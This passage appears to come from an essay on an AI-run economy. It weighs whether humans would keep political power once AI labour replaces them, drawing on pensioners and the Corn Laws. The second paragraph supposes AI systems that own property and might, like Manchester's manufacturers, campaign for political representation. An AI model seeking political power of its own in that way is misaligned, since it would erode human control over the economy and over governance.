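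Pensioners are the usual counterexample, since they do little paid work and still have great political influence. But they have votes, their children care about them, and nearly everyone expects to be old. Humans in an AI-run economy might keep their votes too. Millidge expects their political power to last longer than their economic power, and he thinks the trend towards stronger welfare states makes large payments to people likely. Laine is less hopeful, and argues that governments have looked after their citizens partly because a rich and powerful country needed an educated workforce, a motive that cheap AI labour would remove.

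Much may therefore depend on whether AI systems with property would be content without votes. Britain's manufacturers were not content without political representation. Manchester was one of the largest industrial towns in the world, but it had no member of Parliament of its own until 1832. Its businessmen had secure property and growing fortunes, and they used their wealth to campaign for seats and then for cheaper grain. In 1846 Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, which had kept grain expensive.
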